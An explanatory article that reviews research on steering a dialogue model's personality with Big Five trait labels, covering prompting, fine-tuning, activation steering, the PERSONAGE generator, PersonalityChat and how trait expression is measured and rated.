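# Steering a dialogue model's personality with trait labels: what changes and what stays superficial

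## What a trait label is and how its effect is measured

A dialogue model is a program, today nearly always a large language model, that converses with a person or another program. Without a specified personality, it has a default manner, which in most assistants is friendly, positive and helpful. A trait label is a short specification, such as "high Openness" or "low Agreeableness", that a developer adds to change this manner. Developers want this control for companions, game characters, simulated people and assistants that suit their users. Völkel, Buschek and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants*, cite research in which people liked and trusted an in-car assistant more when its personality matched their own.

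A trait label takes only a few words to write, but it is harder to establish whether the conversation changes to match it. Researchers have tested this since the 2000s, with mixed results. Their experiments differ in where they introduce the trait and how they measure the output, so two results that seem to conflict may concern different things.

### The Big Five

Most trait labels come from the Big Five, the five broad dimensions psychologists use most often to describe human personality. Each dimension runs between two poles. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues used the adjectives below, among others, to write prompts in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023).

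| Trait | Low pole | High pole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | uncreative, uninquisitive | creative, curious |
| Conscientiousness | irresponsible, lazy | responsible, hardworking |
| Extraversion | silent, unenergetic | talkative, energetic |
| Agreeableness | unaltruistic, uncooperative | altruistic, cooperative |
| Neuroticism | easygoing, emotionally stable | anxious, emotionally unstable |

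Psychologists derived these five traits from dictionary words that describe personality. They assumed that people notice and talk about differences between one another, so the differences that matter end up as words. Allport and Odbert collected 17,953 personality terms, and Goldberg later worked with a list of 339 adjectives (Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues, 2020, *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*). People rate themselves or an acquaintance on such a list. Factor analysis, a statistical method, then groups the adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together. For example, people who score high on "talkative" usually score high on "outgoing" too, and a single underlying dimension can account for both. Five such dimensions appeared repeatedly across different lists.

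Those were ratings of people, but Völkel, Schoedel and their co-authors repeated the procedure for voice assistants. They gathered adjectives from a survey, a laboratory session and 30,000 app reviews, merged them with Goldberg's list, and had 744 people rate Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant on the resulting 349 words. The analysis gave ten dimensions, including Serviceable, Confrontational and Artificial, and they did not match the Big Five. Voice assistants of 2020 mostly took commands, so the same ten may not apply to current models. Still, current models don't seem to fit the Big Five either. When Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 language models, four of the five dimensions collapsed into one.

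Neither result rules out using the Big Five as a vocabulary for instructions. The word "talkative" appears in many contexts in a language model's training data, so the model can act on it even if talkativeness is not a dimension along which models differ without such instructions. But a high Extraversion score for a model's dialogue is best read as a sign that the dialogue resembles how extraverted people talk, not as a finding that the model has an extraverted disposition.

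### Trait, fact, role and style

Trait labels are easy to confuse with persona facts, roles and speaking styles, which developers also write for a character. For an invented character called Nora, a trait label might be "high Conscientiousness". Persona facts would be statements about her life, such as "I have three sisters" or "I work from home". A role would define her position towards the other speaker, such as a salesperson in an electronics shop. A speaking style would govern her wording, for instance an instruction to sound rational and unemotional.

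A single sentence can confirm or contradict a persona fact, such as Nora having three sisters, but a trait is a tendency that a reader has to infer from her behavior over several turns. The four descriptions also overlap. A salesperson who asks careful questions about the customer's budget will seem conscientious without any label, and a character who says "I love spending money" will seem the opposite. An experimenter who changes everything at once cannot tell which description caused the effect. For this reason, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, varied trait, role and style independently. Serapio-García and co-authors also separated facts from traits by combining their trait adjectives with fifty short biographies, containing lines like "I like to remodel homes", so that a result would not depend on one character's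 life story.

### Where the trait goes in

The simplest place to put a trait label is the prompt, the text that the model receives before it replies. A developer can write "high Extraversion" there or describe the trait with adjectives. Serapio-García and colleagues built a list of 104 adjectives and added qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to get nine levels for each trait. Prompting needs no training and works on models whose internals are not public. It also makes the trait words easy for the model to repeat.

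A developer can instead put the label in the training data. The developer collects dialogues, marks each with the traits of a speaker, and fine-tunes the model on them, which means continuing its training on this smaller set. Each example contains the label, the conversation so far and the reply that the model should learn to produce. Replies labelled "low Extraversion" differ on average from those labelled "high Extraversion", and training adjusts the model's weights so that it reproduces those differences when given the label. In *PersonalityChat*, Lotfi, De Bruyn and colleagues (2024) trained a small model this way on synthetic dialogues. The model can only learn differences that the dialogues contain, so if the introverts in the data mostly answer "not much", it will learn to express introversion that way.

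Activation steering leaves both the prompt and the weights alone. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations, for every word or piece of a word. To make a direction for Extraversion, a researcher runs the model on descriptions of outgoing people and on descriptions of reserved people, averages the activations $h$ for each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

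$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}}$$

While the model generates its replies, the researcher adds a multiple of this direction at chosen layers, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the high pole and a negative one towards the low pole. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, chose this method because it applies the same change at the same strength whether the model fills in a questionnaire or performs a task. The prompt also contains no trait word for the model to echo. But the method requires access to the model's internals, and the direction may capture other differences between the two sets of descriptions, including their wording.

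### Four ways to measure the effect

Counting features of the text is the simplest way to measure a label's effect. Lotfi and colleagues compared replies by length, by the number of question marks and exclamation marks, and by a sentiment score from a second program. Such counts have some basis in psychology, since extraverts tend to talk more than introverts, in simpler sentences and with a narrower range of words. These measures are exact and repeatable, and they can show that a label changed the text, but not that a reader would notice the trait. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, counted refusal phrases as a sign of caution, but the count had a correlation of −.42 with human ratings of how guarded the models were (correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation). People tended to find models less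 guarded the more refusal phrases they used, and Contreras discarded the measure.

Human raters can judge the trait itself. In a common design they read two dialogues, one from an agent with the high label and one from an agent with the low label, and say which agent shows more of the trait. *FATE-5* (2026) uses a variant in which two agents with different profiles talk to each other and the rater picks between them. This comes closest to what a user would perceive. Raters disagree a good deal, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for luck:

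$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 70 pairs out of 100 and would agree on 50 by chance, kappa is 0.4.

Comparing a high-label dialogue with a low-label one cannot show whether both labels had an effect or only one did, even with more raters. If the high label does nothing and the low label makes the agent curt, the "high" dialogue will still win almost every vote. This could easily happen, because models start near one end of several scales. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which models with no label tend to score high on Openness, Conscientiousness and Agreeableness and low on Neuroticism. Only a third dialogue, from an agent without a label, can show whether each label had an effect.

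Human raters are slow and cost money, so many recent experiments use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the dialogue and returns a score, for example from 1 to 5 on each trait. Judges' agreement with human raters varies. In *PERSONA* (2026), a project on steering personality through activations, three human experts and two judges scored the same 200 responses, and the judges' scores correlated with the experts' above .87. Contreras found a correlation of only .51 between judges and lay raters. My best explanation is that deliberately steered models probably differ more visibly than the 25 models Contreras compared, which were showing their default behavior.

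Judges' verbosity ratings also correlated more strongly with word count than human ratings did (.87 against .44), so a label that only makes replies longer could affect a judge's ratings more than a reader's. Adding a second judge does not solve this problem. Nagao and colleagues had two judges from different companies score the same dialogues, and the scores correlated at between .50 for Agreeableness and .90 for Neuroticism. The researchers note that this shows agreement only among judges, and that people might still see the dialogues differently.

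A questionnaire measures a label's effect without a conversation. The researcher gives the model a statement from a human personality test, such as "I am the life of the party", and asks how well it applies on a scale from 1 to 5. Serapio-García and co-authors presented each statement separately and used the rating the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The self-report can show that a label changed how the model describes itself, but it may be incoherent. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* documents models that often agreed with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". Some statements, like "I leave my belongings around", cannot apply to a program. Even a coherent self-report may not match the conversation, since in Contreras's data self-reports correlated with human ratings at just .09.

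### Three senses of "superficial"

A label can thus succeed on one measure and leave most of the conversation as it was. Critics call this superficial, a word that covers three different failures. An invented exchange can help tell them apart. An agent with the label "high Conscientiousness" has booked a table for two at seven. At five, a friend writes that work has run late and dinner is off. An agent without a label would reply that this is no problem and wish the friend a restful evening. An agent that showed the trait would deal with what the cancellation leaves undone, without needing to mention being organised. It would offer to ring the restaurant before six, while cancelling is still free, and ask whether Thursday at seven would suit.

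An agent can fail by naming the trait without showing it, as in "I'm a very organised person, so last-minute changes are hard for me." This reply reveals the label but does nothing about the booked table. Lotfi and co-authors found similar lines in the dialogues they generated, such as "I am a very conscientious person." These lines can also distort the measurement, because a judge looking for Conscientiousness finds the trait stated outright.

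In another kind of failure, only the tone changes. The agent writes, "Understood. It's important to plan ahead! Let's find another date soon." This is brisker than the default reply and uses the vocabulary of an orderly person, but it proposes no date and ignores the restaurant. The difference would show up in text statistics, and a rater who saw only this line might well vote for it. How much the failure matters depends on the trait. Talking more, and with more enthusiasm, is a good part of what people mean by Extraversion, so a change of tone conveys some of it. Tone conveys little Conscientiousness, because that trait lies mostly in what a speaker remembers and follows up.

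The remaining failure is that the label changes only how the agent describes itself. On a questionnaire, the agent rates itself 5 out of 5 for carrying out its plans with the label, and 3 without it. But when the friend asks whether to ring the restaurant or just not turn up, the agent answers that not turning up is fine, with or without the label. Ratings of ordinary dialogue can easily miss this because a chat may never reach a decision, so detecting it requires a task that involves a choice. Kocielnik and colleagues used two gambling tasks, one with cards and one with a balloon that may burst, on four open models of seven to eight billion parameters. Directions built from trait descriptions usually shifted the questionnaire answers, but they moved the gambling choices no further than random directions did.

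## Personality generators before large language models

Before language models could act on an instruction such as "high Extraversion", a developer had to specify what an extravert's sentence looks like. Many early conversational characters used sentence templates that a designer had marked as suiting a particular personality. Mairesse and Walker drew on psychology instead. Their paper *PERSONAGE* (2007) describes a program of the same name that recommends and compares restaurants in New York. The 2007 version varied only Extraversion. In *Towards Personality-Based User Adaptation*, they extended it to all five traits and 67 parameters.

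### From findings to parameters

Psychologists had counted words in essays, emails and recorded conversations, and had correlated the counts with the speakers' personality scores. Mairesse and Walker translated each finding into settings for a text generator, usually between 0 and 1. Some of the settings for Extraversion were:

| Extraverts, compared with introverts | What the program varies | Introvert | Extravert |
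| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talk more | share of the available facts it mentions | low | high |
| talk about pleasures more than problems | how positive the chosen facts are | low | high |
| use fewer tentative words | hedges such as "it seems to me that" | high | low |
| hesitate less | fillers such as "err" | high | low |
| exaggerate (a hypothesis) | exclamation marks, "really" | low | high |
| use a smaller vocabulary | how common the words are | low | high |

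Translating findings about personality into PERSONAGE's parameters took some guesswork. Extraverts, for example, may produce more words because they convey more or because they repeat themselves, so the program has separate parameters for the number of facts, for paraphrases and for exact repetitions. It also shifts each parameter slightly at random before it writes, so that a character does not use the same phrases every time.

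It was not obvious that this would work, because the correlations in the psychology literature were weak, many came from people's descriptions of themselves, and none came from restaurant recommendations. A tendency that shows up over thousands of words could also easily go unnoticed in a single reply.

### One restaurant, two settings

For a restaurant called Le Marais, the program starts from the claim that the restaurant is the best choice and from five facts: it is French, the food is good, the service is good, the decor is decent, and a meal costs 44 dollars.

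With the introvert settings, the program drops all five facts and keeps only the claim. It picks a grudging wording and adds two hedges: "Err... it seems to me that Le Marais isn't as bad as the others." Three judges rated this sentence an average of 1.83 for Extraversion on a scale from 1 to 7.

With the extravert settings, the generator opens with "Basically, actually, I am sure you would like Le Marais" and then mentions the service, atmosphere and cuisine. It concedes the price before ending with praise for the food, which it gives twice: "it just has really good food, nice food". This version scored 6.17.

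Every difference between the two replies comes from a parameter that someone can look up. The trait here changes the content as well as the tone, since the introvert's reply gives no information about the food or the price.

### How judges rated the five traits

The judges were researchers in psychology, history and anthropology who knew the Big Five but not the program's rules. They read single utterances, imagined that a friend had said them, and filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire about the speaker. Three judges rated Extraversion and two rated the other traits. Mairesse and Walker counted an utterance as correct if its average rating fell on the intended side of the midpoint. They reported Neuroticism as its opposite, emotional stability.

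| Trait | Mean rating, low setting | Mean rating, high setting | Correct, low | Correct, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion | 2.96 | 5.98 | 82.5% | 100% |
| Emotional stability | 3.29 | 5.96 | 80% | 100% |
| Agreeableness | 3.41 | 5.66 | 70% | 100% |
| Conscientiousness | 3.71 | 5.53 | 60% | 100% |
| Openness | 2.89 | 4.21 | 90% | 55% |

The two settings differed significantly for every trait, and 85% of all utterances were correct. Openness was the hardest trait to convey, and the program also conveyed carelessness poorly. Judges found its unconscientious and neurotic utterances unnatural, rating them below 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.78 for the extraverted ones.

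The high settings look almost perfect in this table, probably in part because the baseline ratings were already high. In the 2007 experiment, utterances with random settings averaged 5.02 for Extraversion. Compared with that average, the introvert settings lowered the rating by about 2 points and the extravert settings raised it by about 1. Random settings mix cues from both poles, so they are not quite a default manner, but they are the closest thing here to a speaker without a label.

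Because a personality setting changes many parameters together, the random utterances also helped to identify which individual cues mattered. Exclamation marks had the strongest correlation with perceived Extraversion (.34), ahead of the number of facts (.19), while "err" was associated with perceived introversion (−.23). Agreeableness ratings depended most on content, with a correlation of −.53 for mentioning negative facts. For Conscientiousness, one rule based on a study of blogs made careless speakers call the listener "pal", but the judges rated speakers who did this as slightly more conscientious.

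Judges also gave high ratings for Conscientiousness on little evidence of behavior. An utterance that scored 6.00 begins "Let's see what we can find on Chimichurri Grill" and continues in stiff, formal vocabulary. As with the cancelled dinner, only the tone has changed, and a judge who reads a single utterance cannot tell whether the speaker would follow anything up.

### The shortage of labelled dialogue

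PERSONAGE could only recommend and compare restaurants. Its sentences came from a small handmade dictionary, and a new kind of speech act, such as a request, would probably have needed new rules. Mairesse and Walker learned some of this from data by training a statistical model on 160 rated utterances. Its predictions correlated with the judges' average rating at .59, about as well as the judges agreed with one another. *Trainable Generation of Personality Traits* (Mairesse and Walker, 2011) later presented a trainable version of the generator, but training still meant learning which of the handmade parameters to use.

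Unlike earlier generators, the neural sequence-to-sequence models that came into use for dialogue in the mid-2010s can reply to a remark on any subject. They are trained on many pairs of conversational turns and replies, then read one turn and generate the next word by word. To learn how a trait affects replies, however, they need replies from speakers whose traits are known.

Almost no dialogue labelled with its speakers' personalities existed. To collect it, researchers need people who will both fill in a personality questionnaire and share their conversations, and they need enough people at both ends of each trait. The large dialogue collections came from film scripts, subtitles and paid chat sessions, and did not include questionnaires. Most texts with personality scores were student essays and social media posts, not conversations. Wu and Sakai (2020), in *Response Generation based on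 the Big Five Personality Traits*, still knew of no public dialogue collection with Big Five labels on its utterances. Examples of the same content in the words of different personalities, which a model needs to separate style from content, were even rarer.

Researchers either generated dialogue to order or had a program guess the traits of speakers in existing dialogue.

### Training on PERSONAGE's own output

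In *Controlling Personality-Based Stylistic Variation with Neural Natural Language Generators*, Oraby, Reed and colleagues (2018) used PERSONAGE to generate 88,855 restaurant descriptions as training data. Each set of facts appeared in all five styles: agreeable, disagreeable, conscientious, unconscientious and extravert.

They then trained three networks, giving each different information about the style. The first received no label, and it stated the facts correctly but lost much of the variation in style. The second received a single word for the personality, which makes it the closest precursor to today's trait labels. It reproduced the styles but left out an average of 0.87 facts per disagreeable description. The third received a list of 36 stylistic choices, such as whether to use "you know". It left out only 0.14 facts per disagreeable description and matched the style best. So even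 with plentiful data and no labelling errors, a one-word label worked less well than a list of the stylistic choices it stood for.

The data had a more basic limit because Oraby and colleagues had switched off PERSONAGE's parameters for choosing content, so that all five speakers would state the same facts. This made errors easy to count, but it removed the strongest cue to Agreeableness that the earlier judges had responded to. The remaining differences were mostly in how sentences open and join, so a model trained on this collection can learn little more than a manner of speaking. The unconscientious speaker, for example, begins with "Oh god yeah, I don't know" but describes the same pub as the other speakers.

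Researchers still used the collection. *Neural MultiVoice Models for Expressing Novel Personalities in Dialog* (2018) also trained models on it with one label per style, and *Controlling Personality Style in Dialogue with Zero-Shot Prompt-Based Learning* (2023) used it to test prompting. Lotfi and colleagues later generated their synthetic dialogues with ChatGPT instead of hand-built rules.

### Letting a program guess the traits

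Xing and Fernández (2018), in *Automatic Evaluation of Neural Personality-based Chatbots*, used the scripts of *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. A personality recogniser, a program that estimates traits largely from the kinds of words a person uses, gave each of 13 characters five scores from 1 to 7. The network received these scores as numbers instead of words. If $o$ is the list of five scores, the model computes

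$$v = W \cdot \frac{o - 4}{3}$$

The fraction rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1, and $W$ is a table of weights that the network learns in training. The network receives $v$ at every word of the reply, so the traits can influence each word choice. Because the scores are continuous, a developer can specify a personality that none of the characters has.

To test the model, Xing and Fernández ran the same recogniser on its replies and checked whether a classifier could use the resulting scores to tell the characters apart. For *Friends*, the classifier reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of .23, compared with .16 by chance and .61 for the real scripts. Five invented speakers, each with one trait set to 6.5 and the others to 3.5, were easier to distinguish, with an F1 score of .53 compared with .19 by chance. The extravert was the easiest to recognise and the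 neurotic the hardest.

These differences are real, but they are limited evidence of what a reader would notice. Xing and Fernández removed the 100 most common replies, then pooled 500 replies for each measurement, and no person rated any of them. The same recogniser was used to supply the labels and score the replies, so a model could score well by reproducing whatever that program counts.

Wu and Sakai trained a personality recogniser on Facebook posts by 156 users with known trait scores, and applied it to 220,579 exchanges from film scripts. Six students then saw pairs of replies, one from a chatbot with trait scores and one from a chatbot without, and chose the one that better fitted the target trait. They chose the intended reply 58.3% of the time for Extraversion and 56.7% for Neuroticism, where guessing would give 50%. This is weak evidence because, with 120 choices per trait, guessing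 would match or beat the Neuroticism result about one time in twelve.

Wu and Sakai saw no improvement for the other three traits and did not include them in the human test. A likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the training labels varied too little for a model to learn from them. On its five-point scale, the recogniser scored almost every sentence above 4 for Openness and between 3.5 and 4 for Agreeableness.

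Even where the trait label affected the replies of Wu and Sakai's chatbot, nobody had specified what the effect should be. The chatbot learned it from whatever the labelled film lines had in common, whereas a PERSONAGE developer can look up what high Neuroticism changes. The effect of low Extraversion with high Neuroticism was mostly to add the word "not". Told "My boyfriend left me", the chatbot without traits answered "I'm sorry", and the one with this setting answered "I'm not asking you". The chatbot could still respond to a remark about a breakup, which PERSONAGE could not.

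Better language models did not solve the labelling problem. Saha, Das and Srihari (2022), in *Stylistic Response Generation by Controlling Personality Traits and Intent*, trained one classifier on Reddit comments and another on student essays to mark speakers in two large chat collections as strong or weak on each trait. When they checked 40 examples by hand, they agreed with the Reddit classifier 50% of the time and with the essay classifier 58%. For Extraversion, agreement was 36% with one classifier and 75% with the other, so the meaning of "strong Extraversion" depended heavily on which texts the classifier had learned from. They also counted the use of factual knowledge as high Openness, assuming that people who bring up facts are intellectually curious. About 80% of the Openness labels in a collection of chats about Wikipedia articles were then strong.

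The labels changed the replies only slightly. Saha and colleagues scored each generated reply with their classifier and compared it with the reply a person had given. The correlation was .85 without trait labels and .87 with them. The difference was probably small because the conversation and the facts supplied to the model already determined most of what it would say. Human raters found the replies with trait labels somewhat more relevant, but Saha and colleagues did not ask them whether they perceived the trait.

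Xu, Charles and Hargood (2023), in *Generating Stylistic and Personalized Dialogues for Virtual Agents in Narratives*, evaluated generated dialogue with both a recogniser and human readers, and the results diverged. They trained a model on film scripts labelled by the same recogniser that Xing and Fernández had used. With the better methods of feeding in the traits, the recogniser found all three target traits in over 80% of cases, and Extraversion was the clearest. Thirteen people then read short dialogues by characters who were either high or low on all three traits. These readers noticed differences in Agreeableness and emotional stability with some of the methods, but they did not reliably rate the extraverts as more extraverted with any of the four, and with one they rated the introverts higher. They also rated the dialogues with personality labels lower in quality than those without.

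## PersonalityChat: training a small dialogue model on high and low labels

Once ChatGPT could write a dialogue on request, researchers could choose the traits first and ask for a conversation to match, instead of finding labelled conversations or guessing the traits of existing speakers. Lotfi and colleagues did this for PersonalityChat, which they presented at a workshop in Singapore in December 2023. They then trained BART-large on the dialogues. That model has about 400 million parameters (the weights that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. The experiment shows what a small model learns from labelled examples, but it is weak evidence of how a current model responds to the same label in a prompt.

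### Guessing traits from facts

The characters came from PersonaChat, a collection that Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) built with paid crowdworkers and described in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*. Some workers invented 1,155 characters, describing each in at least five short sentences such as "I am a vegetarian" or "I like swimming". Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing one character and trying to get to know the other, which produced 10,907 dialogues. Most of the sentences describing the characters are persona facts, but a few, such as "I am very shy", state a trait directly.

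PersonaChat has no trait labels, so Lotfi and colleagues gave ChatGPT each character's facts and asked how that person might score on the Big Five, with "probably low", "probably high" or "no clues" as the possible answers. Assigning labels at random would have produced odd combinations, such as high Extraversion for a very shy character. The researchers had to ask for a "rough speculation" because ChatGPT otherwise tended to refuse, pointing out that nobody can label people from so little information.

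Some guesses are sensible and others are far-fetched. ChatGPT guessed high Neuroticism for a character who faints at the sight of blood and has an internet addiction. It guessed high Agreeableness for a schoolteacher partly because the teacher has favourite colours, which it took as a sign of a "desire for harmony". "No clues" was the majority answer for four of the five traits, and the average character received 2.3 guesses of high or low.

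To check the guesses, two expert annotators labelled 100 characters with the same three answers. The table shows how much other sets of labels differed from theirs per character.

| Labels | Traits (out of five) with a different label | Traits with the opposite label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT's guesses | 1.88 | 0.13 |
| Random labels | 3.42 | 0.85 |
| "No clues" for every trait | 2.35 | 0 |

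Lotfi and colleagues reported the first two rows. The last row follows from the annotators' average of 2.35 high or low labels per character, since a program that always answered "no clues" would get exactly those wrong. ChatGPT rarely said "high" where an annotator said "low", and its guesses were much closer to the annotators' than random ones. But random labels are a weak baseline, and ChatGPT got only about half a trait more right per character than always answering "no clues" would.

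### Writing the dialogues

For each character, the researchers drew one to three labels at random from ChatGPT's guesses of high or low. If there were too few, they changed some "no clues" answers to high or low at random. They stopped at three so that a short chat would not have to express four or five traits. They randomized the labels because ChatGPT both guessed the traits and wrote the dialogues. If high Neuroticism always came with fainting at the sight of blood, ChatGPT could express the trait by mentioning the fainting, but it has to find another way to express a label that the facts about the character don't support.

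ChatGPT then wrote each conversation in one pass. The prompt contained both characters' facts, the labels for the second speaker only, and an instruction not to mention the traits directly. It described the speakers as strangers chatting online and set a length of 12 to 16 utterances, each at most two sentences long.

Lotfi and colleagues had also tried having two instances of ChatGPT talk to each other, which is closer to how people converse. This used about ten times as many tokens (words or pieces of words), and ChatGPT often returned to its default long, helpful replies, which prompting could hardly suppress. When ChatGPT wrote both sides in one pass, one speaker sometimes referred to facts that only the other knew. A filter caught the worst of these cases, and ChatGPT wrote them again.

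The finished collection has 10,907 dialogues, one for each dialogue in PersonaChat. Generating it cost about 15 dollars and took 70 hours, not counting trials. ChatGPT's turns were slightly longer than the crowdworkers' (13.7 tokens against 11.7), but its vocabulary was much smaller, at about 11,000 words against 19,000. Part of that gap comes from the crowdworkers' spelling mistakes. ChatGPT also copied more from the persona facts. The longest run of words that a dialogue shared with a fact averaged 3.4 words, compared with 1.8 in PersonaChat.

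In the paper, a crowdworker and ChatGPT each play a character who loves dogs, lives in Alabama, has three sisters and likes tacos. The crowdworker claimed to own nineteen dogs and worked out that each sister could mind six of them during a trip to the ocean, with the last dog coming along. ChatGPT's version, labeled "low Conscientiousness", walks a golden retriever, feels "too clumsy" to skateboard and likes tacos with lots of cheese.

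Apart from the clumsiness, nothing in ChatGPT's dialogue suggests a careless or disorganised person. A model trained on it will learn to associate low Conscientiousness with ordinary small talk. Lotfi and colleagues printed this example to compare the language of the two collections, so it may not be typical of how the dialogues reflect their labels. But the problem is probably general, because two strangers discussing their hobbies rarely have a chance to show carelessness.

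### How the label enters the model

In each training example for BART-large, the input listed the trait labels, then the persona facts, then the last four turns of the conversation, with special markers between the parts. The model learned to produce the labelled speaker's next reply one token at a time. Training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(r_t \mid r_{<t}, T, F, H)$$

where $r_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the reply, $r_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, $T$ the trait labels, $F$ the facts and $H$ the recent conversation. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the reply that ChatGPT actually wrote.

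Under this formula, the label influences the reply only as far as it helps predict the reply better than the facts and the conversation alone. No part of the formula rewards the model for expressing a trait. If someone asks "Do you have any pets?", the facts determine most of the answer, and the label can at most affect whether the speaker sounds pleased about it.

### The labels' effect on length and tone

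For the automatic test, Lotfi and colleagues used the 7,825 conversation contexts in their validation set, which they had kept out of training. The model generated eleven replies to each context: one for each trait set to high, one for each trait set to low, and one without a label. The researchers then compared the averages for length, punctuation and sentiment across the roughly 86,000 replies.

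The sentiment score came from a program trained on reviews, which estimates how likely a text is to belong to each of five ratings, from very negative to very positive. With these probabilities as $p_1$ to $p_5$, the score is

$$s = -p_1 - 0.5\,p_2 + 0.5\,p_4 + p_5$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. A reply with a 60% chance of the second-best rating and a 40% chance of the best one would score 0.7.

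Replies scored higher on all four measures (length, positivity, number of questions and number of exclamation marks) when the label was high Openness, Conscientiousness, Extraversion or Agreeableness, or low Neuroticism. The differences were largest for Openness, Extraversion and Agreeableness.

This is good evidence that the labels changed the model's conversational attitude, which is how Lotfi and colleagues describe the effect, but much weaker evidence of five separate traits. A model that had learned a single scale, from bored and curt to friendly and keen, would produce the same pattern if every socially desirable label moved it toward the friendly end. The averages can't rule this out, although the researchers' counts of typical phrases show some differences between the traits.

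Overall, replies with low labels differed more from the unlabelled replies than those with high labels did. ChatGPT's small talk is pleasant whatever the label, so a model trained on it is already near the high end of most traits and has little room to become more agreeable. Neuroticism is probably the reverse, because its low end is the pleasant one. In the phrase counts, low Neuroticism was the only setting with no phrases that distinguished it from the default. In Mairesse and Walker's restaurant program, the introvert settings also had a larger effect than the extravert ones.

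### What two annotators perceived

Lotfi and colleagues also tested whether readers would notice the traits. For each trait, two annotators compared 100 pairs of dialogues, one from the model with the high label and one with the low label. They chose the dialogue in which the agent showed more of the trait, or called a tie. One annotator was a psychology student who knew the Big Five, and the other had read an introduction to it. The table gives their average votes.

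| Trait | High-label dialogue shows more | Tie | Low-label dialogue shows more | High-label share without ties | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 66% | 18% | 16% | 80% | .56 |
| Conscientiousness | 36% | 40% | 24% | 60% | .29 |
| Extraversion | 64% | 20% | 16% | 80% | .46 |
| Agreeableness | 72% | 14% | 14% | 84% | .49 |
| Neuroticism | 42% | 46% | 14% | 75% | .25 |

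The published vote shares for Neuroticism add up to 102%, so one of them is slightly wrong. Depending on which one, the share excluding ties is between 74% and 78%.

Lotfi and colleagues concluded that the model noticeably expressed Openness, Extraversion and Agreeableness, but did not express Conscientiousness and Neuroticism enough. They did not report the votes with ties excluded, but those votes suggest that the two weak traits failed in different ways. For Neuroticism, the annotators saw no difference in nearly half of the pairs, but when they did see one, it was in the intended direction three times out of four. For Conscientiousness, they often saw a difference in the wrong direction. Of the 60 pairs where they saw a difference, 36 went in the intended direction, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about one time in thirteen.

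The paper prints one pair of dialogues per trait. Lotfi and colleagues chose the pairs to show the labels' effect, so they are better than average, but the Conscientiousness pair is still hard to judge. Both agents play a recovering alcoholic who grew up on a farm and takes many medications. The high-label agent plans its meals ahead to keep to its medication schedule, a clear sign of the trait. The low-label agent likes video games, but it also describes farm work as "hard work, but I loved it", which a reader could reasonably consider the more conscientious remark.

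In the Neuroticism pair, the high-label agent says it is "doing alright", while the low-label agent says it is "doing well". The high-label agent also mentions that its job as a stunt double can be stressful. An annotator could easily miss such small cues in a friendly chat. The difference is more obvious in the Extraversion pair, where the low-label agent says goodbye in its third reply and the high-label agent is still talking about concerts and pets after six replies. The Extraversion label changed how long the agent talked as well as its tone.

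The pair for Openness also raises doubt about whether the labels have separate effects. The low-label agent says it doesn't listen to music, and it calls country music boring after the user mentions singing it for a living. That suggests low Openness, but it is also rude. The agent with the low Agreeableness label uses almost the same words when the user mentions board games: "That sounds boring to me." Lotfi and colleagues asked annotators about only one trait per pair. Annotators could therefore have judged an agent that had merely become less friendly to be lower in Openness, Extraversion and Agreeableness. Asking them to rate all five traits in every pair would have shown whether the effects were separate.

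The comparison also had no dialogue from a model without a label. In the automatic test, which included this baseline, the low labels had the larger effect, so many of the votes for "high Openness" may be reactions to a dull or dismissive low-label agent.

### How far the annotators agreed

Two raters can produce an average vote of 66% whether they agreed or often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, in the last column above, distinguishes these cases by measuring how much the raters agreed beyond chance.

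How much agreement luck produces depends on how often the annotators use each answer. Suppose that both annotators gave the three answers for Openness in the average proportions, but without reading the dialogues. They would agree on

$$p_e = 0.66^2 + 0.18^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.49$$

of the pairs. A kappa of .56 means that they covered 56% of the distance from there to full agreement, so they must have agreed on about $0.49 + 0.56 \times 0.51 \approx 0.78$ of the pairs. The same calculation for each trait gives these estimates:

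| Trait | Agreement by chance | Estimated actual agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 49% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 35% | 54% |
| Extraversion | 48% | 72% |
| Agreeableness | 56% | 77% |
| Neuroticism | 39% | 54% |

The two annotators disagreed on nearly half of the pairs for Conscientiousness and Neuroticism. The kappas for these two traits are "fair" on a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, and the other three are "moderate". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the same scale, acknowledges that the scale's boundaries are arbitrary.

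Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items. If two raters both give one particular answer almost every time, they might agree on 90 pairs out of 100 where chance alone would give 85, and kappa would be only .33. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) discuss this "kappa paradox" in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*. It does not explain the low values here, because the annotators spread their answers most evenly for these two traits, so chance agreement was lowest.

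Careless annotation is also an unlikely explanation. Lotfi and colleagues had two in-house annotators compare pairs of replies, and kappa was .73 for which reply was more natural and .77 for which was better overall. Readers apparently agree much more easily on whether a reply is good than on how conscientious its author is.

### Why two traits stayed weak

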